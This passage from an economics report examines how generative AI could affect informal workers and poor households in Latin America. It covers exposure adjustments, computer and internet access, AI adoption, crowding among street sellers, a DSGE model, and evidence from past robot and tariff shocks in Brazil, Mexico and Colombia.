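The equal weights imply that union membership protects a clerk exactly as much as working in a tiny shop does, which nobody has shown. The formula also keeps the adjustment small. Few informal workers belong to a union, so φ rarely rises above two thirds, and for most informal workers it is one third. If about 52% of workers are informal, about 6% are union members and the wage groups are of equal size, the average φ is about 0.25. Even at full strength, the adjustment would then move a typical worker only a quarter of the way towards the least exposed occupation.

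Averaging makes sense if each barrier slows adoption a little, but one barrier may be enough to stop it. If the hardware shop keeps its accounts in a notebook and the owner does not intend to buy software, the clerk's risk of displacement is close to the minimum, whatever his union status or pay. Using the largest of the three values instead of their average would give him a score of 5.33, but it would give the same score to the unionised clerk at a large insurer, which seems far too low.

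Another problem is that the wage term, W, depends on how an occupation's wage ranks against those of other occupations, so a fixed share of occupations always counts as low-wage. If every wage in Brazil fell by half, W would stay the same. The term captures which Brazilian jobs are unusually cheap compared with American ones, but not that Brazilian labour is cheaper in general, which is the main reason to expect slower replacement.

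Ciaschi and colleagues applied the formula to Brazil, one of the few countries whose household survey records union membership. Informality lowered the scores of workers with little schooling the most, while unions and relative wages gave more protection to those with more schooling. Together, the adjustments had a slightly larger effect on the better educated. The study's job-loss simulations use the unadjusted scores, so its poverty estimates do not reflect these barriers.

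### Who has a computer at work?

The formula has no term for computers or internet access. Gmyrek and colleagues estimated access separately in 2024, assuming that workers need a computer at work to benefit from generative AI. They started with four Latin American countries in the PIAAC survey, which asks workers directly whether they use a computer at work. In Mexico and Peru, 5.1 to 5.4% of all workers had a job with augmentation potential and used a computer, while 8.5 to 8.7% had such a job but no computer. In New Zealand, the figures were 11.8% and 2.3%.

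To cover 16 countries, the researchers estimated a logit model, which predicts the probability of a yes or no outcome, on about 112,000 workers in the PIAAC countries. The model predicts whether a worker uses a computer from the worker's occupation, age, sex and schooling, and from the country's income per person, internet use and broadband subscriptions. Occupation matters most. The odds of using a computer are about 15 times as high for a general clerk as for an otherwise identical sales worker. The researchers then applied the model to workers in household surveys and multiplied the probability that AI could augment a worker's job by the probability that the worker uses a computer. If 23% of a group have jobs that AI could augment and 70% of the group use a computer, 16.1% could benefit now and 6.9% could not.

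By this method, 44% of women's jobs with augmentation potential and 50% of men's lack a computer. That is about 17 million jobs, 7 million held by women and 10 million by men. By contrast, most people in jobs with automation potential already use a computer, except in Nicaragua, Guatemala and Honduras, where about half do not.

The gap is wider for the poor. The World Bank gives these figures for Brazil, and the last column multiplies them.

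| Brazilian workers | Could benefit from generative AI | Of those, use digital technology at work | Could benefit now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Living in poverty | 8.5% | 40% | 3.4% |
| Not living in poverty | 14% | 60% | 8.4% |

Workers who are not poor are 1.6 times as likely as poor workers to have a job that AI could improve, and 2.5 times as likely to have both such a job and the equipment to benefit.

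The 17 million figure is uncertain. The PIAAC interviews in Latin America took place between 2014 and 2017, and by 2022 the share of people using the internet had risen from 40% to 74% in Peru and from 57% to 78% in Mexico. The model accounts for this growth, but much of it came from phones, so the model may predict computers in workplaces that have none. On the other hand, the method counts hairdressers and market traders with smartphones as cut off from generative AI, although they could use a chatbot on their phones.

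In their 2026 global study, Gmyrek and colleagues measured internet access instead of computer use at work and found a much smaller gap. Of 441.8 million jobs where AI is more likely to help workers than replace them, workers without internet access hold 66.9 million, or 15%. This figure does not replace the estimate of about half for Latin America, because the sample of 49 countries includes rich ones with almost no gap. In Chile, nearly all workers in such jobs have internet access, with little difference between rich and poor households.

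The newer measure is generous because the Latin American surveys record whether the household has an internet connection, so a bricklayer whose daughter studies online at home counts as connected. The newer study therefore estimates who could reach an AI tool at all, while the older one estimates who has the equipment to use AI on an office task.

Both find that most workers in the jobs most at risk of automation are already online. This holds even in low-income countries, where 13.2% of graduates have such jobs and 72% of those graduates have internet access.

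### Buffer or bottleneck?

Some economists see informality as a buffer against AI. Tiny firms can't afford much software, low wages reduce the savings from replacing people, and a self-employed worker has no employer to dismiss her. Slow adoption would also give governments and families time to adjust. IMF economists write in IntelliNews' *How Artificial Intelligence can boost productivity in Latin America* that the region's relatively low exposure may help it avoid more immediate disruption. The best evidence for this view comes from Nicaragua, Guatemala and Honduras, where half of the workers whose jobs AI could automate don't use a computer.

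The same barriers can also keep workers from benefiting from AI. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation and could make 16.2% meaningfully more productive. In high-income countries, the figures are 14.2% and 18.7%. For every job at risk, therefore, 3.6 could become more productive in poorer countries, compared with 1.3 in rich ones. This advantage shrinks if many of the workers who could benefit cannot use AI. Gmyrek and colleagues (2026) conclude that developing countries may experience the disruption sooner than the benefits.

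The two readings are compatible because the barriers affect different people. Informal workers are mostly in jobs where AI can do little of the work, so slow adoption protects them from only a small risk. The clerks and call-centre workers who face the largest risk tend to work for formal firms with computers, so the barriers give them little protection. The bottleneck reading therefore fits the evidence better in most of the region. The buffer reading is more plausible in the poorest countries and for people like the clerk in the hardware shop, who do office work for tiny firms. None of the studies includes a count of these clerks.

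A worker needs her own access to AI to gain from it, but she can lose work even if only her customers have it. A graphic designer in Tegucigalpa with an old computer and no subscription gains nothing from image generators, but she can still lose work if the restaurants that used to hire her start making their own menus with AI.

Any buffer against AI may not last. In Peru, the share of people who are offline fell from 60% to 26% in seven years. At that pace, a family whose main earner is 35 can't count on poor internet access to hold AI back for the rest of that person's working life.

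### AI on a cheap phone

If a phone is enough to use AI, the 2024 study overstates the bottleneck. According to the World Economic Forum's *How AI is reshaping the future of informal work* (2025), informal workers already use digital tools such as WhatsApp and mobile payments. AI tools could help them find work, overcome language barriers and build a work record that strangers can check. Someone who already takes orders by text message would not need a new device or much training to ask a chatbot for help with a price quote.

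The World Bank makes a similar case for "small AI", meaning tools that work with little power or connectivity. Some are small models that run on a phone without a connection, and others are large models that people reach by text or an ordinary voice call. By 2024, a model with 3.8 billion parameters (the numbers that store what a model has learned) could match the first ChatGPT, a level of performance that took 540 billion parameters in 2022. Models with up to 10 billion parameters can run on a phone or laptop, but they need between 2 and 20 gigabytes of memory, more than many cheap phones have available.

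A few of these tools have good evidence. Rori, a mathematics tutor that works by text message, costs about $5 per student to run, and in a randomised trial in Ghana it raised scores by roughly a year's worth of learning. Ask Viamo Anything answers spoken questions over an ordinary phone call, so its users don't need internet access or the ability to read. But the examples the World Bank describes come mostly from Africa and India and concern schooling, health and farming advice, so they do not show that chatbots raise the earnings of street vendors in Latin America.

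Tan (2026) argues in *AI and the Informal Economy*, published in the IMF's magazine, that AI can raise informal workers' earnings without making them formal first. His example is Grab, a Southeast Asian platform for rides and deliveries, which he has an interest in presenting well. Grab uses AI to judge borrowers by their earnings on the platform. Last year it lent $3.2 billion to drivers and merchants, 68% of whom had never had formal credit before. Drivers' average earnings per hour online rose by 5.5%, and Tan credits an AI assistant for merchants with a 15% increase in sales.

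These figures show that AI can reach informal workers on a large scale, but they are weak evidence of how much it helps them. A rise of 5.5% in a year could come from higher prices or demand, and Tan does not compare the drivers with similar workers outside the platform. Merchants who choose to use the assistant may also be the ones whose businesses were already growing. First-time credit is a more convincing benefit, since a formal lender matters to someone who would otherwise borrow from an unlicensed one. But the loan depends on staying with the company, which deducts repayments from the borrower's daily income.

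The IMF economists conclude that bringing more people into formal work will help the region benefit fully from AI, which is almost the opposite of Tan's policy conclusion. Formal status hardly matters for an electrician who wants help writing quotes, but it matters more for the larger gains from reorganising a business around new software, which take credit, staff and training.

Better access alone would not close the gap between poor and better-off workers. If every Brazilian worker had digital technology at work, 8.5% of the poor and 14% of the rest could benefit from generative AI. The ratio between the two groups would fall from 2.5 to 1.6, but the difference would grow slightly, from 5.0 to 5.5 percentage points. Most poor workers have jobs that AI can't do much to improve, according to the 2023 scores. Tools that process speech and photographs may have since changed that for some trades,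 but the estimates don't reflect this.

### Who uses AI in Latin America?

The World Bank estimates that 17% of working-age adults use generative AI in the region's median country, but use varies widely across the region. NeoFeed, a Brazilian business site, reports from the Bank's 2026 work that Brazil, Mexico and Colombia are driving adoption, largely because of their strong financial technology companies. The Rio Times cites a 2025 survey by the consultancy PwC in which 71% of Brazilian professionals had used an AI tool at work in the previous 12 months, against 54% worldwide. Brazil's rate was the highest of the 48 countries surveyed.

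The 71% and 17% figures may be closer than they look. Managers, professionals, technicians and clerks make up about a third of Brazilian workers in Ciaschi and colleagues' data. If 71% of them used AI and nobody else did, about 24% of all workers would be users. PwC also counts anyone who tried a tool once in a year. Its survey therefore describes Brazilian office workers and probably provides very little information about the country's informal workers.

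Use is even more concentrated by type of work. A World Bank analysis finds that in middle-income countries, information technology workers account for 48% of AI use and teachers for 24%. In Latin America, these groups make up only about 1.1% and 3.6% of workers. If the region follows the same pattern, less than 5% of its workers account for nearly three quarters of its AI use.

The analysis also finds that the AIOE correlates with actual use, which supports using exposure scores to predict who will take up AI. The correlation doesn't show that the scores predict who will lose work. Teachers use AI a great deal, but GENOE rates them as hard to replace. Clerks top most exposure rankings, yet they share the remaining 28% of use with every other occupation outside technology and teaching. If a company installs software that answers its customers automatically, the clerks who used to answer them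 will not appear in the data as AI users.

The World Bank says that AI is spreading much faster than earlier technologies. Electricity took about 40 years to reach lower-income countries and the internet about 20, while middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. The share of firms using AI in developing countries has caught up with that in the US, but the gaps are wider for more complex uses, and between small and large firms. Firms that have not adopted AI mainly blame a lack of knowledge and high costs. Developing countries still lag behind rich ones overall. Their lower exposure to AI explains only part of the difference, so the barriers probably slow adoption beyond what the mix of jobs would predict.

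Adoption can be slow even where workers have computers and internet access. *Voices of change* (2026) draws on more than 60 interviews with workers, business leaders and unions in Mexico, Chile, Colombia, Argentina and Costa Rica. It covers call centres, graphic design, journalism, copywriting and software development, which are all highly exposed to AI and mostly computer-based. Even so, it describes the use of generative AI in the region as limited, although the technology is already changing people's tasks and how much employers expect them to produce.

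## How could AI hurt households whose own work is not exposed?

The self-employed electrician from the earlier example could lose income because of AI even if it never does any of her work. Exposure scores describe only a worker's own tasks, so they leave out the effects of job cuts elsewhere, such as at an insurance company or a call centre. Some of the people laid off will look for informal work and compete with those already doing it. They will also have less to spend in local shops, and their families will lose a formal wage and the social security that comes with it. If firms stop creating entry-level office jobs, young people from poorer families will lose a way to move into better jobs. AI could also help the same households by lowering prices or creating other work, so the net effect is hard to predict.

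### More sellers for the same customers

Fields (2005), in *A guide to multisector labor market models*, explains that economists picture informal work as a last resort that anyone can enter, as work that people prefer to a formal job, or as a mixture of the two. Displaced office workers are more likely to compete with street sellers than with electricians, because a clerk can't quickly get the training and tools an electrician needs, and selling snacks on the street takes much less. Kudva (2019), in *Rethinking Informalization*, treats street vendors as the typical example of the informal work that absorbs people without enough to do.

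Suppose 100 street sellers in one district each earn $11 a day, in purchasing power dollars, after paying for their stock. Ten clerks lose their jobs to AI and start selling too. If customers spend no more than before, 110 sellers share the same $1,100 and each earns $10. The original sellers have lost 9% of their earnings, although AI can do almost none of their work.

The ten clerks lose $12 a day each, and the 100 original sellers lose $1 each. Nearly half of the $220 in lost earnings therefore falls on people who never worked in an office. If a seller lives with her mother, who has a pension worth $6 a day, their income would fall from $8.50 per person to $8.00, below the poverty line of $8.30. If more than ten of the 100 sellers live this close to the line, the layoffs will push more sellers' households than clerks' households into poverty.

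Demand probably isn't completely fixed, since some customers may buy more when there are more stalls or lower prices. The table shows what each of the 110 sellers would earn if customers changed their spending.

| Change in customers' spending | Total earnings per day | Earnings per seller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Down 5% | $1,045 | $9.50 |
| None | $1,100 | $10.00 |
| Up 5% | $1,155 | $10.50 |
| Up 10% | $1,210 | $11.00 |

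Spending has to grow as fast as the number of sellers just to keep earnings where they were.

The damage also depends on how many trades the newcomers enter. About 13% of the region's workers are in sales. If 1% of all workers lost office jobs and all moved into sales, average earnings there would fall by about 7%, assuming total spending stayed the same. If they spread evenly across all informal work, earnings would fall by less than 2%. Existing workers would lose about the same total in both cases, roughly one informal income for every newcomer, but a family can cope with a 2% cut much more easily than a 7% one.

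### Losing the only formal wage

The electrician's family would become poor if her husband lost his job as a clerk and found only informal work at half the pay. Yet a researcher who classified the household by her occupation would count it as barely exposed.

His job also provides benefits that household income doesn't include. A formal employer pays towards a pension, and in Mexico, for example, an employee's social security also covers health care for a spouse and children. If the family loses that cover, it might have to pay for a hospital stay just as its income falls. A steady salary also helps an electrician get through months when she has few customers.

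Other members of the family may respond by working more. If a teenage son leaves school to sell phone accessories, the household recovers some income now, but he gives up part of his education and adds to the number of street sellers.

### Less spending nearby

Office workers buy lunches, haircuts and taxi rides, often from informal workers. Suppose that, in the street-selling example, a tenth of what the clerks and sellers earn ends up as street sellers' earnings. The sellers' total earnings would then fall by about another $24 a day, including the effect of the sellers spending less themselves, and each would earn about $9.78 instead of $10. In this example, competition from the newcomers does more harm than the fall in spending.

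The balance between lost spending and new competition would differ from place to place. Kudva quotes the researcher Pérez-Sáinz's description of street vending as an economy in which "the poor produce for the poor". Sellers in a poor neighbourhood have few customers with office jobs, so they would lose little if office workers spent less, but they could still face new competitors. People who sell lunches outside an office tower could lose most of their customers in one round of layoffs.

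### Office jobs that never appear

In today's rich countries, clerical work gave many women their first paid jobs and many young people their first step into a career. Gmyrek and colleagues warn in their 2026 study that poorer countries may miss this stage, because AI could take over much of the work before firms there hire people to do it. They call this a "white-collar bypass" and compare it to premature deindustrialisation, in which factory employment begins to shrink while a country is still fairly poor.

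No one is laid off when a firm decides not to create a job, so this loss would not appear in unemployment figures or exposure scores. Suppose the electrician's daughter has just finished school. She might earn $22 a day as a receptionist, like her father, or $11 selling food if she can't find office work. Either income would make the family better off than before. But if her father then lost his job and found no other work, her receptionist's salary would leave the family with $9.50 per person per day, which is above the poverty line, while her earnings from selling food would leave them with $6.75, which is below it.

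A lot may be at stake, because the sectors most exposed to AI increased their share of employment in low- and middle-income countries between 2012 and 2023, while the share of the least exposed sectors fell, according to the World Bank. In Kenya, services such as finance and information technology accounted for only 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019. Young women have the most to gain from more office jobs. According to a World Bank blog post on graduate employment, one in five young people worldwide were neither working nor studying in 2023, and two thirds of them were women.

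The idea that AI could prevent new office jobs from being created is still a prediction based on what AI can do. It fits some Latin American countries better than others. Ecuador has few clerical workers, so much of its growth in office work could still be to come. Argentina already has many, so the more likely problem there is that existing jobs disappear or employers stop replacing people who retire.

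AI could also open office work to more people. The World Bank points out that people with less training can enter an occupation if AI reduces the expertise it requires. Someone with a secondary education might be able to prepare accounts that used to require a diploma. That would help school leavers from poor families, although pay could fall if many more people could do the work.

### How AI could help these households

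Lower prices are one possible benefit. If AI cuts an insurer's costs and competition forces it to lower its premiums, its customers have more to spend on other things, perhaps an electrician. Poor families may gain little at first, because they spend much of their income on food and housing, which AI does little to make cheaper. The World Bank expects AI to improve services such as teaching and health care, but says that nobody has measured the full effect on incomes yet. AI can also push prices up by increasing demand for electricity. Electricity demand from AI-related data centres grew by 17% in 2025, and Brazil is among the ten countries that attract the most foreign investment in data centres.

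Higher demand could save some of the exposed jobs. Suppose ten clerks handle 1,000 insurance policies and AI doubles the number each can handle. The company then needs only five clerks, unless lower premiums bring in more customers. With 1,600 policies it would keep eight, and it would have to sell more than 2,000 to hire anyone. Few of the formal firms that the World Bank surveyed in six developing countries, including Mexico, expect AI to reduce their staff over the next three years. But a firm can grow by taking customers from smaller competitors, so total employment could still fall.

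Economists also expect AI to create new tasks. In the first half of 2025, the share of jobs requiring AI skills was more than five times as high in rich countries as in middle-income ones, where Argentina, Brazil and Colombia were among the leaders. But software developers, systems analysts and web developers accounted for 40% of the AI jobs in low- and middle-income countries in 2024, and few laid-off receptionists could move into that kind of work.

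Manufacturing may offer more to households without graduates. In 2025, Mexico exported more AI-enabling goods, which include semiconductors and other electronics, than any other developing country except China. Factory and construction workers can benefit from investment in this industry even though AI can do little of their work.

AI tools can help some informal businesses directly but may hurt others. The World Bank describes an AI business adviser for small firms in Kenya that improved results for owners who were already doing well and worsened them for those who were struggling. The struggling owners were more likely to follow generic advice that did not suit their business. If the number of customers is fixed, as in the street-selling example, successful sellers could also take business from weaker ones.

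### A model of formal and informal work

*Cheaper AI, More Informality* (Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, 2026) combines several of these effects in a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model of a typical Latin American economy where half of all work is informal. In the model, households and firms plan ahead, and prices and wages adjust until supply equals demand. Only formal firms use AI, and they import all of it. Informal businesses use only labour.

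The two sectors produce according to these equations:

formal output = A_f × K^0.4 × Z^0.6  
Z = [0.1 × M^ρ + 0.9 × L_f^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ  
informal output = A_i × L_i^0.65

K is ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, and M is imported AI. L_f and L_i are formal and informal labour, and A_f and A_i measure productivity in each sector. Z combines AI and formal labour into one input. The exponent of 0.65 means that 10% more informal labour produces only about 6.4% more output, because informal workers have little equipment.

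The most important number is σ (sigma), the elasticity of substitution between AI and formal workers. If AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, firms use σ% more AI per worker. Cheaper AI raises the share of spending that goes to AI when σ is above 1 (AI and workers are substitutes), and raises the share that goes to workers when σ is below 1 (they are complements).

Suppose a firm spends $10 on AI and $90 on workers, and the price of AI halves. The table shows how the firm would divide the same $100 if wages didn't change.

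| | Before | Substitutes (σ = 1.5) | Complements (σ = 0.8) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI per worker, compared with before | 1 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Spending on AI | $10.00 | $13.60 | $8.80 |
| Spending on workers | $90.00 | $86.40 | $91.20 |
| Change in number of workers | | −4.0% | +1.3% |

But the firm's costs have fallen, so it will probably sell more and need more staff. With σ at 1.5, its total spending on AI and workers would have to grow by about 4% for it to keep all its workers. Because of this growth, formal employment in the full model falls only when σ is above about 1.35, not as soon as it passes 1.

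Montes-Rojas and colleagues then simulate a 1% fall in the world price of AI. The table shows the changes summed over 20 quarters, in thousandths. The ranges reflect different assumptions about how quickly returns to informal labour diminish.

| | Substitutes (σ = 1.5) | Complements (σ = 0.8) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal employment | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| Informal employment | +0.5 to +0.6 | +1.1 to +1.3 |
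| Real wage | +4.5 | +16.6 to +16.7 |
| Foreign debt | −0.1 | −0.2 |

These effects are tiny, and Montes-Rojas and colleagues warn against reading them as percentage-point changes. If they are proportional changes, formal employment in the substitutes case would fall by an average of about 50 jobs in a country with 10 million formal workers.

Formal employment shrinks if AI replaces workers and grows if it complements them, but wages and informal employment rise in both cases. Cheaper AI makes the formal sector more productive and the country richer, so people buy more informal goods and services, and their prices rise. If AI replaces workers, informal employment grows about five times as much as formal employment falls, so most of the extra informal work comes from people choosing to work more because wages are higher, rather than from displaced formal workers. If AI complements workers,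 informal employment still grows slightly faster than formal employment, so the results don't show that complementary AI would make the workforce more formal.

### How far to trust the model

Nobody has directly estimated σ for AI and workers in Latin America. Montes-Rojas and colleagues base their range for σ partly on exposure studies, and read a flat relationship between income and the C-AIOE as a sign that AI complements workers. The flat relationship is weak evidence about σ, because it results partly from the C-AIOE's high scores for jobs such as domestic service.

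The results also depend on whether consumers switch easily between formal and informal goods. If they do, formal employment falls only when σ is above about 1.88. If they tend to buy the two together, formal employment falls at first even when σ is 0.8, because growing demand for informal goods draws workers away from formal firms.

The simulated price change is also much smaller and shorter-lived than the real one. In the simulation, AI becomes 1% cheaper, then its price gradually returns to normal, with about 12% of the cut left after five years. In reality, the price of AI output as good as the first ChatGPT's fell by more than 99% in two years. The model uses an approximation that works for small changes around a starting point, so multiplying its results by 99 would not give a reliable forecast.

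In the model, the outcome is worse when firms reorganise around AI but its price does not fall. Formal employment, output and wages drop, and families spend less on informal goods. Informal employment then falls too, so the informal sector does not absorb the workers who have lost formal jobs. This happens whether AI replaces or complements workers, although the effects are smaller when it complements them.

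More basically, the model can't show who becomes poor, because it has a single representative household that receives all wages and profits, as if the whole country were one family sharing its income. When a clerk loses a job in the model, the gains of other workers and business owners automatically make up for the lost wages.

The model assumes that formal and informal jobs pay the same wage and that workers move freely between them. A clerk who earned $22 a day at an insurance company would therefore earn $22 a day selling snacks. This rules out the drop in income from formal to informal work, which is the main cause of poverty among displaced workers.

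The paper divides the household's gains by type of income, but the figures are hard to reconcile with its other results. In this breakdown, informal labour income falls by 0.38% when AI complements workers, although informal employment and the wage both rise in that simulation. Formal labour income falls by 0.15% when AI substitutes for workers, although the wage rises far more than formal employment falls.

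Fields also describes crowding models, which suit this problem better. In these models, formal jobs pay more but are limited in number, and everyone who can't get one takes informal work, which pushes informal earnings down. In Montes-Rojas and colleagues' equation for informal output, a 10% increase in the number of informal workers lowers informal pay by about 3% if prices stay the same. If customers' total spending stays the same instead, prices fall too and pay drops by 9%, as in the street-selling example.

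A crowding model could therefore show street sellers becoming poorer even if the country's average wage rose. Montes-Rojas and colleagues plan a version with two types of household, in which formal households can save and informal ones spend everything they earn, so the two groups could fare differently. But unless formal jobs in the model also paid more than informal ones, it would still leave out the pay cut that a displaced clerk would face.

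## What did earlier technology, trade and job-loss shocks do?

The street-selling example assumes that laid-off clerks start selling snacks straight away, and the model by Montes-Rojas and colleagues assumes that workers move freely between formal and informal jobs that pay the same. Earlier shocks in Latin America can be used to test both assumptions. Since the 1990s, the region's workers have faced cheaper imports, robots in their own factories and robots in the American factories they compete with. The most detailed evidence comes from Brazil, where many people who lost formal jobs eventually found informal work, but often only after years without any work.

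### Comparing regions

Nobody can observe what would have happened to a country without robots, so economists compare regions within it. The robot studies adapt a method from Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, who applied it to the United States. Each region gets an exposure score, which here counts robots in use and has nothing to do with what AI could do:

regional exposure = Σ (industry's initial share of the region's jobs × robots per 1,000 workers in that industry nationwide)

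Suppose the car industry has 10 robots per 1,000 workers and no other industry has any. A city with 5% of its jobs in car plants has an exposure of 0.5, and a city with 1% has 0.1. If unemployment rises faster in the first city as robots spread, after allowing for differences such as residents' age and schooling, the researchers attribute the gap to robots.

Firms buy robots when business is good, so a booming car town may install robots and hire people at the same time, which would hide any harm from the robots. The researchers therefore use only the part of robot adoption that they can predict from adoption in the same industries in other countries, mostly in Europe, where local conditions in Puebla or Córdoba hardly matter.

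The results are always relative because the method compares regions. If jobs grow by 10% in most regions but only 6% in regions with many robots, the estimated effect is a loss of about 4%, although no region lost jobs overall. The estimates also leave out gains or losses that all regions share, such as lower prices.

### Robots in Argentina, Brazil and Mexico

Brambilla, César and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of Robots in Latin America*, applied the method to household surveys from 2004 to 2016. They compared 32 urban areas in Argentina, 27 states in Brazil and 32 in Mexico. Over those years the number of robots rose from 2,500 to 20,000 in Mexico, from 200 to over 10,000 in Brazil, and from almost none to 2,000 in Argentina.

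The table applies their estimates to a region with its country's average exposure in 2016, compared with a region that had no robots. The three countries share one set of estimates because each has too few regions to be estimated separately. Informal employees are those without pension rights.

| | Robots per 1,000 workers | Unemployment rate | Informal share of employees | Formal employee jobs |
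| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argentina | 0.17 | +0.6 points | +1.5 points | −4.4% |
| Brazil | 0.09 | +0.3 points | +0.8 points | −2.4% |
| Mexico | 0.28 | +1.1 points | +2.4 points | −7.2% |

The losses look too large to come from robots alone. With Mexico's mix of jobs in 2004, they amount to more than 90 formal jobs per robot, compared with Acemoglu and Restrepo's US estimate of about six jobs of any kind. Brambilla and colleagues urge caution about the size of the effects, and suggest that regions with more robots may also have adopted more software or outsourced more work. The direction of the effects is more reliable, although the loss of formal jobs is not statistically significant under a stricter test that allows for shocks shared by regions with similar industries.

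Brambilla and colleagues conclude that informal work acted as a buffer. Their estimates suggest that regions with more robots gained informal employees and self-employed people, and with Mexico's job mix these gains would roughly match the formal jobs lost. But both estimates are so imprecise that the true gains could be zero. There is stronger evidence that the informal share of employees rose, but that share would also rise if formal jobs disappeared and nobody found informal work.

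Unemployment and informality rose most among workers aged 18 to 35 and hardly at all among those over 50. Workers with secondary schooling saw the largest rise in informality, while those with less schooling were the only education group whose unemployment rose. Brambilla and colleagues attribute this to the less educated having fewer formal jobs to lose, since 48% of them already worked informally, compared with 28% of people with secondary schooling.

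Average pay fell slightly in formal and informal jobs, but neither change is statistically significant. The clearest losses were among formal employees aged 36 to 49 and informal employees aged 50 to 65. Brambilla and colleagues don't measure poverty in this study.

### Robots in American factories

A Latin American worker can also lose a job to a robot in another country. Faber (2020), in *Robots and Reshoring*, studied 1,805 local labour markets in Mexico from 1990 to 2015. He measured each market's competition from American robots by combining the number of robots each US industry installed, that industry's reliance on Mexican imports, and the number of local people working in the industry's export factories.

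Over the period studied, American robots lowered the share of working-age people in jobs by 0.43 percentage points in a Mexican labor market with average exposure. Across Mexico, this amounts to about 270,000 fewer jobs, or slightly more than one for each robot installed in the US. The whole effect came after 2000, when robots became cheaper and more common. The losses fell mainly on machine operators with primary schooling. Employment rose slightly in retail and other services, which probably took in some of the displaced workers.

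Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (2019), in *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, find that between 2004 and 2014 one more robot per 1,000 American workers lowered the growth of Mexican exports per worker to the US by 6.7% but did not affect wage employment. Their results match Faber's on exports but differ on what happened to workers. Faber points out that his measure uses the location of industries before robots arrived, while theirs uses data from the 2000s, when some factories may already have adjusted.

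Colombia is a cleaner test of how foreign robots affect jobs because it had only 124 robots of its own in 2016. *U.S. Robots and their Impacts in the Tropics* (Kugler, Kugler and colleagues, 2020) uses social security records covering about nine million formal workers per quarter from 2011 to 2016. It estimates that each new American robot eliminated about one formal job in Colombia, or between 63,000 and 100,000 in total. Dismissals rose and wages fell in the industries and places that faced the most competition. Women, older workers and people in small and medium-sized firms fared worst.

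Kugler, Kugler and Rodrigo, who also worked on the 2020 paper, later followed 2.9 million formal workers from 2009 to 2016 in *US Robots and their Impacts in Developing Countries* (2025). Workers in highly exposed industries earned about 1.4% less than those in barely exposed ones, but they did not spend fewer years in formal work. People who found a job at another firm in the same industry avoided the loss, while those who moved to a different industry or place lost the most. The total of 63,000 to 100,000 lost jobs now looks less certain, although both results could be right, because the 2020 paper compares combinations of industry and place and the 2025 paper compares industries.

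The 2020 paper also finds smaller losses where informal work is common, and suggests that informality absorbs part of the shock. The data are not enough to test this directly, because social security records don't show whether someone who disappears from them is working informally, looking for work or retired.

### Brazil's tariff cuts

Brazil cut its average import tariff from 30.5% to 12.8% between 1990 and 1995. Clothing and rubber lost more than 30 percentage points of protection, while farming and mining lost little, so the shock was much larger in some regions than in others. Because the cuts ended in 1995, researchers can see how long the damage lasted.

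Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2017), in *Margins of Labor Market Adjustment to Trade*, followed about 585,000 people who in December 1989 were aged 25 to 44 and had formal jobs in farming, mining or manufacturing. The study compared workers whose home regions had tariff cuts that differed by 10 percentage points, about the gap between the least and most affected tenths of regions.

By 2010, workers from the harder-hit region had spent 9.9 fewer months in formal jobs, against an average of 125 months for the whole sample. They had also lost formal earnings worth 1.8 years of their pay before the cuts. The lost months explain less than half of the lost earnings, so most of the loss probably came from lower pay in formal jobs. The records leave out informal earnings, so the total fall in income was smaller.

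These averages include many people who never lost their jobs. If the whole loss had fallen on one worker in five, each of them would have missed more than four years of formal work.

In Brazil, the earnings gap between regions hit harder by tariff cuts and other regions kept growing for 15 years after the cuts ended. By contrast, an American study by Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan found that dismissed workers' earnings partly recovered. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak think the Brazilian losses grew because investment slowly moved elsewhere. Firms in the harder-hit regions didn't replace worn-out machines, which made the remaining workers less productive and further lowered demand for them. Workers didn't move to better-off regions in noticeable numbers.

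The employment records cover only formal jobs, so Dix-Carneiro and Kovak used census data to study people without them. The table shows how a region with a 10-point larger tariff cut differed from others, after adjusting for age, sex and schooling.

| | By 2000 | By 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working-age people without a job | +3.0 points | No clear difference |
| Working-age people in informal work | A smaller rise | +5.3 points |
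| Earnings in informal work | −4.3% | No clear difference |
| Earnings in formal work | Lower | −15.9% |

Informal work therefore did absorb people, but mostly in the second decade. The early rise was mainly among informal employees and the later one among the self-employed, which suggests that some people started working for themselves after failing to find an employer. The census doesn't follow individuals, so this sequence is an inference from regional totals. Other Brazilian research supports it. Menezes-Filho and Muendler followed manufacturing workers for a year at a time and found that tariff cuts made them more likely to leave work, but no more likely to move into informal jobs. Meghir, Narita and Robin found that unemployed Brazilians moved into informal jobs four to five times as often as into formal ones.

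By 2000, informal workers in harder-hit regions were earning 4.3% less, which fits the worry that newcomers push down everyone's income, as in the street-selling example. By 2010 the earnings gap had mostly closed, even though the gap in informal work had widened. Customers may have started spending more as the regional economy recovered. Or the newcomers may have been more skilled than existing informal workers in ways the census doesn't record, which would have raised average earnings and hidden losses among the people already there.

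Findings from neighbouring countries are broadly similar. According to the studies that Brambilla and colleagues review, informality in Argentina rose first in the industries that lost trade protection and later in the rest of the economy. In Chile, competition from Chinese imports reduced unskilled workers' employment and pay and increased informality.

### Informal work or no work

Whether people in a hard-hit region became informal or stopped working depended partly on how strictly the government enforced labour law. *Enforcement of Labour Regulation and the Labour Market Effects of Trade* (Ponczek and Ulyssea, 2021) studies the same tariff cuts and measures enforcement by the driving distance to the nearest labour inspection office, because inspectors travel by car and visit firms in distant towns less often. It counts only offices that existed before the cuts.

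After a large tariff cut, informality rose by 10 percentage points in regions far from a labor enforcement office, while the share of people without work barely changed. In regions close to an office, informality rose by 3 points and the share without work rose by 3.9 points. Formal employment fell more where enforcement was weak, but more formal firms survived there, probably because they could keep some workers off the books.

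Remote towns differ from cities in many ways besides inspections. Ponczek and Ulyssea controlled for distance to the state capital, inequality, local public spending and earlier levels of informality, and the results held. Some other difference could still affect the results, but only if it changed during the 1990s and varied with where the inspection offices were.

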